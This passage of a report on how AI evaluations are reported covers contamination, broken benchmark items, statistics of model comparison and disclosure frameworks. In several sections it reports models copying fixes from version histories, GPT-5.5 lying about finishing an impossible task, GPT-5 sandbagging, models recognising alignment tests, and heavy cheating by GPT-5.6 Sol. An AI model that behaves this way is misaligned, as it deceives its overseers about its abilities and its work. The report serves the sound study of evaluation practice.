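Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, examined this second route by having an agent read transcripts from SWE-bench Pro. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's summary of the work, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 Max retrieved the fix from the project's version history or the public web in 63% of its successes. When Cursor sealed the history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor has its own competing model, but that model's score dropped by a similar amount. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test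 is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had also found models copying solutions from version histories and dropped the benchmark.

Cursor's figures show that the number of cases found can be a poor guide to their effect on the score. If the 63% applies to the runs behind the 87.1% score, counting every retrieved fix as a failure would have lowered the score to about 32%. But the model scored 73.0% with the shortcuts closed, so it could apparently solve most of those tasks without retrieving the fix. By the same reasoning, METR's figure of 6 hours for GPT-5.4 may be too low. Rerunning the evaluation with the shortcut closed gives a better estimate than rescoring, but it costs more, and restricting web access may also block documentation that an honest programmer would use.

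A report on a public benchmark should state whether the agent could access the web or the version history. It should also describe any test of whether the model had memorized the benchmark, including which models were tested, how many items showed contamination, and how the score changes when those items are removed. Private or newly written tasks reduce the risk of contamination, and OpenAI prefers them where possible.

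### Broken test items

The same OpenAI study audited the tests for 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and a separate team rechecked every problem they flagged. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of one particular solution. For example, one test imported a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentioned, so a correct fix with a different function name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work that the description did not include, such as tests for three bugs when the description covered only one. Another 5.1% had other flaws.

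The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI chose, which models often failed and which were therefore more likely to have flaws. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If all 82 were unsolvable, the highest possible score would be about 84%, close to the best published score at the time, 80.9%.

An audit of failed tasks finds tests that are too strict, but it will tend to miss tests that are too lenient, because models pass those. Expert review can also miss flaws. OpenAI had created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 tasks to remove such flaws.

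SWE-bench Pro had similar problems. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken, and the company withdrew the recommendation it had made in February. The Decoder describes the flawed tasks as too strict, too vague or misleading.

If every model failed every broken item, the ranking would stay the same and the gaps between models would shrink. Broken items do more damage when some models can pass them. Let q be the share of items that are broken, v a model's pass rate on the sound items and b its pass rate on the broken ones. Its score is

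S = (1 − q)v + qb

Suppose that 30% of the items are broken and that two models each pass 80% of the sound ones. A model that works only from the task descriptions might pass none of the broken items and score 56%. Another that has memorized the original fixes for half of the broken items might pass those too and score 71%. The 15-point gap comes entirely from contamination, since the two models do equally well on the sound items.

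The formula can also show when a score is suspiciously high. If 30% of SWE-bench Pro is broken, a model that solved every sound task would still need to pass 57% of the broken ones to reach 87.1%, Claude Opus 4.8 Max's score before Cursor closed the shortcuts. Some of those passes could be lucky guesses at vague tasks, but a score that high should prompt someone to read the transcripts.

An impossible task can also produce a false success. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task. According to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card, the model lied about completing it in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. A scorer that relied on the agent's own account would have counted those samples as successes. Misconfigured test environments can also raise or lower a score, and testers sometimes discover them only after the fact.

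Reports should state how many items reviewers checked, how they chose them, how many were flawed, and the score on the items that passed review. They should also say if the reviewers checked only items the model failed.

### Sandbagging and evaluation awareness

Sandbagging is harder to detect because a deliberate wrong answer can look just like an honest mistake. Testers therefore give the model a reason to avoid a high score. Apollo Research, for example, tells the model that good results might lead its developers to remove the capability or block the model's release. It also asks the same questions without this incentive, and lower accuracy with the incentive is evidence of sandbagging. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 sandbagged to avoid losing capabilities.

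GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model that did not sandbag, or deliberately underperform, on any of Apollo's tasks that gave it an incentive to do so. It answered every question correctly in both versions of one test, with and without the incentive. In another test, which rewarded a score below 50%, its accuracy was 99.6%.

Apollo also read the model's reasoning. In the test with 99.6% accuracy, 52% of the samples with the incentive showed moderate or stronger signs that the model recognised a test of its alignment (whether its aims match those its developers intended), compared with none of the samples without the incentive. In some of its reasoning, the model called the exercise a "sandbagging/deception eval".

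A report could truthfully summarise all this as "we tested for sandbagging and found none". A reader would probably conclude that GPT-5.5 does not hide its abilities when it has a reason to, and that sandbagging did not lower its other capability scores. The full finding shows only that GPT-5.5 did not hide its abilities in a test that it often appeared to recognise. It might behave differently where it saw no sign of a test.

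In the other 48% of samples, the model's reasoning did not mention a test. Even if every wrong answer fell among these, accuracy there would still be about 99.2%, so the model nearly always answered correctly whether or not it mentioned a test. This is some evidence that awareness of the test did not affect its accuracy, but it would be nearly conclusive only if the model always mentioned a test when it recognised one. The International Network warns that a model may be aware of a test without saying so, and that measuring unspoken awareness remains an open research problem.

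The awareness rate in the counterfactual was 0%, so the cue probably came from the incentive text that Apollo added. The 52% rate is therefore a reason to doubt whether this kind of sandbagging test can reveal what a model would do with a real incentive. Ordinary capability tests contain no such text, so the rate isn't evidence that GPT-5.5 recognises them as often.

A count of how often a model mentions being tested is more informative if the report also records what the model thinks the test is for. OpenAI reports that in one of Apollo's sandbagging tests, GPT-5.6 Sol was completely wrong about the test's purpose in about 70% of samples. A model that misreads a test may change its behaviour in ways unrelated to sandbagging.

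These checks require access to the model's raw reasoning, which OpenAI has given to Apollo and METR since GPT-5. They may also become less reliable as models improve. METR finds GPT-5.6 Sol's visible misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because it suggests that OpenAI would also detect something worse. If later models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to evade detection.

A report on sandbagging should state accuracy with and without the incentive, the number of samples, the rate of apparent awareness in both conditions, and whether the testers could read the reasoning. The GPT-5.5 system card includes the main percentages but not the number of samples.

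### Naming, checking and reporting

Reports can give very different amounts of information about any of these hazards. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reporting framework that includes a group of items called "contamination, gaming & awareness". Under such a heading, an author could name a hazard, state that someone checked for it, or report what the check found. The wording below is invented, but the figures come from the METR and Apollo cases.

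| | Reward hacking | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Named | "Agents may exploit shortcuts in our tasks." | "Models may underperform on purpose." |
| Checked | "We reviewed transcripts for shortcuts." | "We tested for sandbagging." |
| Reported | "Correcting for hacked successes cut the estimate from about 13 hours to about 6." | "Accuracy was 99.6% under the incentive. Signs of awareness appeared in 52% of samples, against 0% without it." |

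When a report names a possible confounder, readers learn what could go wrong in any test of that type, but not whether it affected the reported score. A statement that someone checked for it is evidence of effort, but readers can adjust their view of the score only if they also know what the check found and how much it could have missed.

A report that says only "We found none" omits how thorough the check was. Suppose reviewers read n randomly chosen transcripts and find no reward hacking. With 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. That is 10% for 30 transcripts and 0.3% for 1,000, roughly the number of runs in one of METR's evaluations. These limits assume that the reviewers catch every case, and they double if the reviewers catch only half.

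Evaluators can estimate how many cases an automated scanner misses by comparing its output with human labels on a sample of transcripts, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends. To interpret a scan that found no cases, readers need to know the number of transcripts and the share of known cases that the scanner catches.

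## What it means for disclosure to be complete enough

Nobody can publish every fact about a test, so readers need a way to tell when a report has disclosed enough. Calling a report "complete" does not settle the matter, because people use the word for four different properties:

- Every item on a form or checklist has an entry (reporting completeness).
- Another party could run the test again.
- A reader could work out what the score means.
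- Nothing left undisclosed could plausibly overturn the report's claim (sufficiency).

A report can answer every question on a disclosure form and still not let outsiders repeat the test. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied a "railfree" version of the model and access to its raw reasoning. METR could fill in every field of a form about that test, but outsiders without the same access still could not repeat it. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, and they concede that even a highly detailed report may not allow replication because the model version, harness or test may be private.

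A test that anyone can repeat may still give a misleading score. On the airline-booking test described earlier, HAL's general-purpose harness averaged 30% because the grader skipped about half of its runs. Another group using the same software would probably have got a similar score, which would have made the wrong figure seem reliable. Reuel and colleagues point out that a report can contain every setting needed for a re-run and still document too little for a reader to interpret the score. For example, it may omit the benchmark's known limitations or what its designers meant to measure.

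A report can disclose enough even if it leaves most of the reporting form blank. Suppose a developer claims only that its model found a previously unknown flaw in a certain program, and publishes an exploit that independent engineers confirm. The report could omit the temperature, budget, harness and number of attempts, because none of these could make the claim false. If the developer claimed that the model usually finds such flaws, the report would need to include the number of attempts.

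### How completeness scores are computed

Evaluation Cards, the reporting framework by Reuel and colleagues, calculates reporting completeness for each benchmark from 28 fields. A simple field scores 1 if it has an entry and 0 if it does not. A field with several parts scores the share of parts that have entries. If s(f, b) is the score of field f for benchmark b, the completeness of b is the plain average:

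C(b) = (1/28) Σ s(f, b)

For re-running a test, the framework uses far fewer fields and a stricter rule. A result on a plain question-and-answer test needs only the temperature and the maximum number of tokens. A result for an agent also needs the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run, although one passage of the paper leaves the harness off this list. Let pop(f, r) be 1 if result r has an entry for field f, and 0 otherwise. The framework then calculates

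G(r) = 1 − Π pop(f, r)

A single empty required field makes the product 0, sets G to 1, and flags the result.

The two measures can give very different results. MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, has entries for 26 of the 28 fields, yet 98% of the results reported on it lack a setting needed to re-run them. The 28 fields mostly describe the benchmark, so a well-documented test can fill most of them even when a developer reports almost nothing about its own run.

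Neither measure accounts for how much a missing fact could change the score. For a plain test, the re-run fields include temperature, which had no clear effect in the experiment described earlier, but omit the company hosting the model, even though the choice of company moved GLM-4.6's score by about 40 points. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that their re-run fields also omit random seeds and hardware.

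STREAM, the standard by McCaslin and colleagues, also has 28 items, but the items are different and a person grades them. On each one, an evaluation summary gets 0 points if it falls below the "minimum" level, 0.5 if it meets the minimum, and 1 if it meets the "full credit" level. These levels capture differences that a yes-or-no field would miss. For example, a brief list of the prompting methods, tools and harness meets the minimum for elicitation, while full credit also requires the token or time limits and the sampling settings.

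McCaslin and colleagues tried to make STREAM's grading consistent by having five people score two model reports with a late draft of the standard, then clarifying the criteria. They state that STREAM grades only the reporting, so a report on a badly flawed test can still comply. A report can earn full credit on alternative test conditions by explaining why the testers tried none. This rewards honesty but doesn't tell the reader how much the score would have changed under other conditions.

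### What equal weighting hides

In Evaluation Cards, each field is worth 1/28 of the completeness score, or about 3.6 percentage points. One field records the evaluation score and another records whether the benchmark is still maintained, so omitting either lowers completeness by the same amount. Contamination currently does not affect the completeness score because the framework records it only in free text. Reuel and colleagues describe adding a structured field for contamination as one of their most important next steps. They also warn that developers may treat a high completeness score as evidence of a good test, and they assign no grades or pass marks.

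Unequal weights would help only partly, because the right weights depend on the claim. For example, the token limit matters more for a claim about a system's maximum capability than for a comparison of systems run under the same limit.

Averaging across fields also lets a well-documented field make up for an empty one. Disclosure is insufficient if a single undisclosed difference could reverse the result, even if 27 other entries are good. As with the re-run flag, one gap is enough to fail, but for sufficiency only a gap that could change the claim counts.

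### A six-point lead

In an invented example, a report claims that model A is better than model B at fixing software bugs because A solved 73% of 500 tasks and B solved 67%. The report gives the benchmark, scoring rule, temperature and token limit, but does not mention that the two models ran in different harnesses.

A reader might start by asking whether the 6-point lead is just chance. If the scores came from independent samples of 500 tasks each, the standard error of the gap would be

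√(0.73 × 0.27/500 + 0.67 × 0.33/500) ≈ 0.029

The 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 5.7 points, so the interval for the gap runs from 0.3 to 11.7 points and barely excludes zero.

In practice, both models would usually attempt the same tasks, and an item-by-item comparison would use this fact. Let a be the share of tasks that only A solved and b the share that only B solved. The standard error of the gap is then

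√((a + b − (a − b)²)/500)

If A alone solved 65 tasks and B alone solved 35, the margin of error falls to 3.9 points and the interval narrows to between 2.1 and 9.9. To calculate this, a reader needs the results for each task or at least those two counts. Publishing the counts would take one line and strengthen the claim considerably.

The undisclosed harness is a bigger problem. In the Epoch AI tests described earlier, switching harnesses moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points. In a shared harness, B would lead by 5 points if A's harness had raised its score by that much, and A would lead by 17 if its harness had lowered its score by the same amount.

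Let Δ be the largest plausible advantage that A got from its harness and M the margin for chance, both in points. Adding the two is a cautious way to allow for both problems. The claim that A is the better model survives if

6 − Δ − M > 0

Δ would have to be below 0.3 points with independent samples, or below 2.1 points with the item-by-item comparison. Readers have no reason to assume the effect is that small when the report does not mention the harness, so the report does not disclose enough to support its claim.

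Now suppose the report disclosed that A ran in the Hermes Agent harness and B in the OpenClaw harness. Zheng and colleagues found that Hermes Agent scored 1.9 points higher than OpenClaw with each of the three models they tested. Subtracting this difference from A's lead leaves 4.1 points. The table compares what a reader could conclude in each case.

| Disclosure about the harness | Lead of model A, in points | With margin for independent samples | With margin for item-by-item comparison |
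|---|---|---|---|
| None | −5 to 17 | −10.7 to 22.7 | −8.9 to 20.9 |
| Hermes Agent for A, OpenClaw for B | 4.1 | −1.6 to 9.8 | 0.2 to 8.0 |
| Same harness for both | 6 | 0.3 to 11.7 | 2.1 to 9.9 |

The figures for the two named harnesses rely on an effect measured with other models, and A or B might respond differently. The lower limit of 0.2 is therefore too close to zero to support much confidence. Naming the harnesses still removed most of the uncertainty, but only because someone had already compared them.

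### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

The margin for chance depends on whether the claim is about these 500 tasks or about tasks of this kind. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) calls performance on a fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set "generalized accuracy".

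Benchmark accuracy varies by chance only because a model may succeed on one attempt at a task and fail on the next. If A and B each got the same result every time they attempted a given task, the 6-point lead would have no margin of error. Generalized accuracy also varies with which tasks the benchmark happened to include. The margins of 5.7 and 3.9 points above are for generalized accuracy and would usually be too wide for benchmark accuracy.

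Whether a report estimates benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy can change its conclusion. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The same data could then be good evidence that A beat B on the benchmark but leave it uncertain whether A is better at that kind of task.

Keller and colleagues demonstrate a technique called a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates the abilities of the tested models and the difficulties of the questions together. In a simple version, if p is the chance that model m answers question i correctly, then

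log(p/(1 − p)) = θₘ − dᵢ

Here θₘ is the model's ability and dᵢ is the question's difficulty, which the analyst assumes follows a bell curve across questions. This approach needs more assumptions than a simple average, but it gives narrower intervals if they hold. The analyst can check some of these assumptions against the data.

The technique also separates two kinds of variation that an average hides: differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question. The models NIST tested averaged roughly 83% on two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems. When they read small tables of data, they were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. When they judged whether arguments were valid, they were less consistent on each question, but their performance varied less between questions. Adding questions would therefore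 do most to make the average for the tables more precise, while repeated runs would be more useful for the arguments.

NIST wants evaluators to adopt an explicit statistical model and disclose its assumptions. For the comparison of A and B, a sentence or two would be enough to state which kind of accuracy the claim concerns, how many times each model attempted each task, and whether the analysis compared results task by task. This would clarify the margin for chance but not the effect of the harness.

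### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

Epidemiologists often have to interpret a comparison without data on some important difference between the groups. One response is sensitivity analysis, which calculates how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to explain the result away. VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, proposed a summary measure called the E-value. For a ratio RR greater than 1, it is

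E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

In the example, the ratio of success rates is 73/67, or about 1.09, and the E-value is about 1.40. An unmeasured confounder could explain the whole lead if it were associated with both the choice of model and success by a factor of 1.40 each, but not if both associations were weaker. By comparison, an exposure that triples the rate of a disease has an E-value of about 5.4.

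VanderWeele and Ding also recommend an E-value for the end of the confidence interval closest to no effect. With independent samples, the lower limit of the ratio is about 1.004, which gives an E-value of 1.07. A very weak confounder would therefore be enough to make A's lead indistinguishable from chance.

The E-value comes from a more general formula, which allows the two associations to differ. Let RR_EU be the factor by which the confounder is more common with A than with B, and RR_UD the factor by which it raises the success rate. Together they can inflate the observed ratio by at most the joint bounding factor:

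BF = (RR_EU × RR_UD)/(RR_EU + RR_UD − 1)

If testers had used a strong harness for 70% of A's runs and 50% of B's, the ratio of those shares, RR_EU, would be 1.4. The harness would also have to raise success by a factor of 1.4 to explain A's lead, because (1.4 × 1.4)/(1.4 + 1.4 − 1) is about 1.09.

The problem is much worse when developers test only in their own harness. A always runs in the strong harness and B never does, so RR_EU is infinite and the bounding factor reduces to RR_UD, the effect of the harness alone. A harness that raises success by a factor of 1.09 would take B from 67% to 73%, which would account for A's entire lead. An evaluator who published only the E-value of 1.40 would therefore overstate how robust the result is.

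Effects of that size are common. Zheng and colleagues tested three models, whose success rates in the best harness were 1.14, 1.16 and 1.63 times those in the worst. The ratio between Hermes Agent and OpenClaw was only about 1.03, which is too small to explain a lead like A's.

### Where the analogy fails

The formulas assume that the confounder comes before the treatment. A harness that A's developer tuned to A is a mediator, so the formulas do not strictly apply to it.

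The E-value also depends on whether the analyst counts successes or failures. B failed 33% of the tasks and A failed 27%, so the failure ratio is 1.22 and its E-value is 1.74. This matters less in medicine when a disease is rare and researchers have an obvious reason to count cases. For benchmark scores, stating how many points of harness effect would erase the lead is clearer, since the gap is 6 points either way.

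Health studies usually include smokers both among people who took a drug and among those who didn't, so researchers who record smoking can estimate its effect within each group. If an evaluation runs each model in only one harness, its report has no data for estimating the harness's effect on each model. Results from other models can suggest a range for that effect, but the earlier experiments showed that harness effects vary by model.

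The E-value covers only confounding, not errors from a faulty grader or from test items that reject correct answers. One model's lead over another could therefore have a very high E-value and still come entirely from a scoring error.

The most important difference is that epidemiologists often cannot measure the missing confounder, whereas evaluators know which harness they used and can often run the other one. A sensitivity analysis helps readers who have only the finished report, but it is a poor reason for evaluators to leave the harness out of that report.

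### One result under three scoring rules

An evaluator can also publish the result under each of several defensible assumptions. METR did this in June 2026 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had a higher detected cheating rate than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. The table gives the estimated time horizon under each way of scoring the runs with detected cheating.

| Treatment of runs with detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
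|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | – |

Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is very wide. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

If METR had published only the 11.3-hour estimate, it would have followed its usual method and the figure would have looked fairly precise. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that this estimate puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. Under either of the other rules, GPT-5.6 Sol would be far ahead of Opus 4.6. The ranking therefore depends on which rule is used, and a reader who saw only one estimate would not know that.

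The three estimates do support a weaker claim, that the horizon is at least about 5 hours, provided that METR caught most of the cheating. The interval starts at 5 hours under the strictest rule, and the other two rules give higher figures. Undetected cheating would count as success and raise all three estimates.

METR also concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and development. The time-horizon estimates were too uncertain to rely on, so METR based this conclusion on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Readers can see how METR reached its conclusion, but they cannot check all of the evidence because the report does not list those scores.

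The report also discloses that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve it before publication. METR understood the review to be about confidential information and did not change its conclusions in response. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public facts, so METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A checklist score could not show whether a developer had kept an unfavourable finding out of such a report, but stating the terms of the review plainly at least lets readers allow for the possibility.

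### Bounds that nobody has measured

Sufficient disclosure seems to require numbers that often do not exist. Evaluators often do not know how a new model would perform in other harnesses, how many points contamination added, or whether the model recognised the test without mentioning it. If a report had to rule out every possible confounder, no report would pass and the criterion would be useless.

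The criterion covers only plausible confounders, but people will disagree about what is plausible. An evaluator can avoid part of this dispute by publishing the break-even value, which doesn't require a measured bound. In the example, the report could state that A's lead would be indistinguishable from chance if A's harness gave it an advantage of more than 2.1 points. Readers can then compare that figure with what they believe about harness effects, and update their view when someone publishes a better measurement.

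A break-even value should apply to the combined effect of all undisclosed differences. Three advantages that each raise A's success rate by 3% would together multiply it by about 1.09, enough to explain the lead, even though each looks too small to matter alone.

Some of the missing bounds are also cheap to measure. The evaluator could run A in B's harness on the same 500 tasks. If A scored 72%, its lead in that harness would be 5 points, more than the item-by-item margin of 3.9. If it scored 70%, the lead would be 3 points, too small to support the claim. Even in the most expensive harness, running the 350 tasks in Zheng and colleagues' experiment with GLM 5.1 cost only $525. A developer that advertises a lead over a rival can usually afford one extra run, even with a more expensive model.

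METR changed both its task suite and the software that runs its evaluations, and compared the effects of the two changes. It reported that the new software accounted for a relatively small share of the shift in its time horizon estimates. Readers comparing old and new estimates can therefore tell roughly how much the software mattered.

When nobody has run an experiment, disagreements between published scores can give a rough bound on the error. Evaluation Cards flags a model when its scores on the same benchmark differ by more than 5% of the scale. GPT-5's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, ranged from 84.7% to 98.9% across three organisations, and Reuel and colleagues think differences in set-up are the likely cause. A reader who knew nothing about the set-up behind another MATH-500 score could reasonably allow for a similar error. This method works only if several parties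 have tested the same model. Some apparent disagreements may also involve different tests, because the Evaluation Cards software matched benchmark names correctly in only 77.4% of a checked sample.

The objection still has some force because an evaluator who wants a favourable result can choose a narrow range and call it plausible. To address a related problem, McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state what evidence would have changed their conclusion and whether they registered this in advance. Evaluators could likewise state where each bound came from and whether they chose it before seeing the scores. If the details are too sensitive to publish, STREAM accepts an attestation from an independent party that has seen them. The attestation would be evidence of sufficient disclosure only if that party had considered whether the withheld details could change the conclusion.

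If an evaluator can neither measure nor defensibly estimate a bound on a confounder's effect, it should make a narrower claim. The report on A and B could drop the claim that A is the better model and state that A, in its developer's harness, solved 30 more of the 500 tasks than B did in its developer's harness.

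## What model cards, system cards and reporting checklists ask for

Most evaluators base their reports on an existing format, such as the model card, or on a checklist, a government guideline or a law. Few of these documents cover all the confounders described so far. The model card, the most widely adopted format, was designed before language models routinely used tools.

### From model cards to system cards

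Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). They worried that developers were releasing models without explaining where the models worked well. A system with high average accuracy might fail for older women, for example, without anyone noticing until after its release. A model card is a page or two long and has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. The factors are things that performance may vary with, such as the people in a photograph, the camera or the lighting. The quantitative analyses give separate results for each factor.

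One of the paper's example cards describes a model that detects smiles in photographs. Suppose such a model f gives each photo xᵢ a number and labels it a smile if the number is at least some threshold τ. If yᵢ is the correct label and there are n photos, the accuracy is

A = (1/n) × (number of photos where the label from f(xᵢ) ≥ τ matches yᵢ)

The model card has a place for everything in this formula. The model goes under model details, the threshold under metrics, and the photos and labels under evaluation data. There is little else to report because the model processes each photo once, with no tools and no budget.

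An agent's score also depends on its harness and budget, and none of a model card's nine sections is about either. Mitchell and colleagues did not intend the sections to be exhaustive, so an author could describe the harness under metrics or caveats. But a card for a coding agent could fill in every section, even reporting results for each programming language, without mentioning that the agent was allowed 100 million tokens per task.

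A system card describes a whole product, including the model and its filters and other safeguards. OpenAI published one for its image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022 and another for GPT-4 in 2023. The longer format has room to describe harnesses and budgets but no fixed template, so a developer can describe the harness carefully for one test and leave it out for the next.

McCaslin and colleagues found little consistency in the details developers give about their tests. They also warn about developers changing public benchmarks. When testing o3, OpenAI turned ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test about laboratory procedures, into an open-ended one to make it harder and more realistic. This may well have improved the test, but guessing alone scores 25% on questions with four options and almost nothing on open-ended ones, so a reader who missed the change could badly misjudge how o3's score compares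 with earlier ones.

### Checklists for test results

STREAM gives developers a fixed list of things to report about each test. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and limited the first version to chemical and biological benchmarks. Its 28 items fall into six groups:

- the threat that the test is relevant to
- how the testers built and graded the test
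- elicitation
- the model's performance
- the human or other baseline
- how the developer interpreted the results

Some items apply only to certain tests. Three are only for tests graded by people, three only for tests graded by a model, three for tests with a human baseline, and two for tests without one. A model-graded test with a human baseline would therefore have 23 items to report.

STREAM mainly adds items that link a score to a decision. If a model scores 60% on a test of virology skills, readers can't tell whether to worry unless they know how experts do on the same test and what score the developer would have considered dangerous. STREAM has items for both. It also covers how long the developer allowed for interpreting the results before deployment, and any notable disagreements about what the results meant.

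None of STREAM's 28 items specifically covers contamination, reward hacking or evaluation awareness. Reward hacking is less of a problem when a model answers a set of biology questions than when an agent has access to files and the web. McCaslin and colleagues expect extending STREAM to cybersecurity to be relatively straightforward, but many cyber tests use agents, so an extension would need at least an item on reward hacking.

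Staufer and colleagues (2025) designed Audit Cards to record who the auditors were, the scope and methods of their work, their access and resources, the integrity of the process, and any independent review. These circumstances can affect the result. An auditor with a week of access through the public interface will probably find fewer problems than one with two months and access to the model's raw reasoning. The terms on which OpenAI reviewed METR's report, described earlier, would belong on an Audit Card.

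EvalCards, from Dhar and colleagues (2025), are short disclosures for researchers, practitioners and regulators. They are separate from the similarly named framework in the previous section, which has 28 fields per benchmark. Eval Factsheets, from Bordes and colleagues (2025), are questionnaires about an evaluation's context, scope, structure, method and reliability, with both mandatory and recommended questions. Because they mainly document the test itself, a benchmark's designer could complete one factsheet for everyone who uses the benchmark, but each user would still have to report their own harness and budget.

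### OpenAI's playbook

OpenAI's May 2026 playbook, written with agents in mind, says reports should include six things: the claim, the content of the evaluation, the tested system (including the harness and any safeguards), the budget, the elicitation methods and the validity checks. For the validity checks, evaluators should explain how they looked for problems such as reward hacking and how confirmed cases affected the score.

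The budget part covers turns, tokens, attempts, time and cost. Where it applies, OpenAI also wants the expected cost per success. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, it takes 1/p attempts on average to succeed, so

expected cost per success = c/p

An attack that works 2% of the time at $10 per attempt costs $500 per success on average. Many criminals could afford that, even though a 2% success rate might look reassuring. This calculation assumes that the attacker can recognise a success and that failures are due to chance. If the model can never break into certain targets, more attempts on them are wasted, and the average across all targets is misleading.

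OpenAI hopes that the playbook will inform national and international standards. It has an interest in what those standards contain, because outside evaluators test its models. In particular, it asks outside testers of its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline in Codex, its own coding harness. This is reasonable, because many customers use the models through Codex and testing in a bare harness may understate what the models can do. Testers can also use other harnesses.

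The risk of bias is greatest when evaluators compare OpenAI's models with a competitor's. The playbook gives the open-source command-line version of Codex as an example of a harness that evaluators could use for every system. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse on *PolyWorkBench* in Codex than in Claude Code, so running both companies' models in Codex could put Anthropic's at a disadvantage. In a test of dangerous capabilities, OpenAI has the opposite incentive, because a stronger harness makes its model look more dangerous. Evaluators can reduce the problem by publishing the Codex score beside one from a harness that none of the tested developers built.

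### Government guidance

NIST's draft AI 800-2 is voluntary guidance on automated benchmarks. Its three parts cover setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST took comments on the draft until 31 March 2026, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science was still citing the initial public draft in July.

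According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the NIST draft says evaluators should consider publishing results for each test item as well as the total, and should qualify their claims. The draft lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. It also warns that prompt format and the task environment may shift results in ways the statistical analysis does not account for.

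The Princeton researchers, who had tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, want reports to show how consistently an agent performs. Two agents could each average 70% on 100 tasks, with one always solving the same 70 and the other having a 70% chance on every task. Over five runs, the first would solve 70 tasks every time, but only about 17 tasks would be solved by the second in all five runs, because 0.7⁵ is about 0.17. A company could avoid giving the first agent the 30 tasks it fails, but the second could fail any task. The average score would not reveal this difference.

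Their comment also gives a reason to publish transcripts. A language model checked transcripts from a customer-service benchmark against a set of rules and found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all models, which final scores would not have shown. The researchers are recommending their own reliability measures to NIST, but the argument for repeated runs does not depend on those measures. In their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), civil rights and civil society groups praised NIST's effort to make evaluations more valid and reproducible.

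A second NIST draft, AI 200-2, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), sets out a method for designing an assessment. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. An organisation states its objectives, defines what to measure, runs the tests and interprets the results. NIST invited comments on the draft until 6 October, including from businesses that use evaluation reports. *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) notes that the draft has no standard list of tests that every system must pass. It also warns about Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once people aim for it. Marks, a risk consultant, suggests that readers ask what an evaluation left untested. This is a good question for buyers to ask vendors, because a report can be complete on every test it includes and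 still omit the one that matters to them.

NIST is also working on templates. In its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI datasets* (2025), an outline that also covers models, NIST asks which items should be required, recommended or informative, and how the templates should include information about testing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* reports that a group in NIST's AI consortium will develop standard cards for datasets, models and tests. In November 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened comments on another draft ("SI" stands for super intelligence).

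The International Network's document of July 2026 is also voluntary. It builds on AI 800-2 but leaves tests of agents to other guidance, so it says little about harnesses. Its most useful addition is to ask evaluators to record the settings they tried and discarded, and to choose settings on different questions from those used for the final score. It asks for this because an evaluator who tries twenty prompts and publishes the best score has partly fitted the prompt to the test. As a starting point, it suggests keeping 20% to 30% of the questions for the final score.

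Splitting the questions into sets makes the final score less precise. With a 500-question benchmark, the score might be based on only 100 questions. For a model that gets 70% right, the 95% margin of error would then be about 9 points, compared with 4 points for all 500. The Network says that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that the number of questions in each set matters more. Evaluators with small benchmarks may do better to tune their prompts on a different test.

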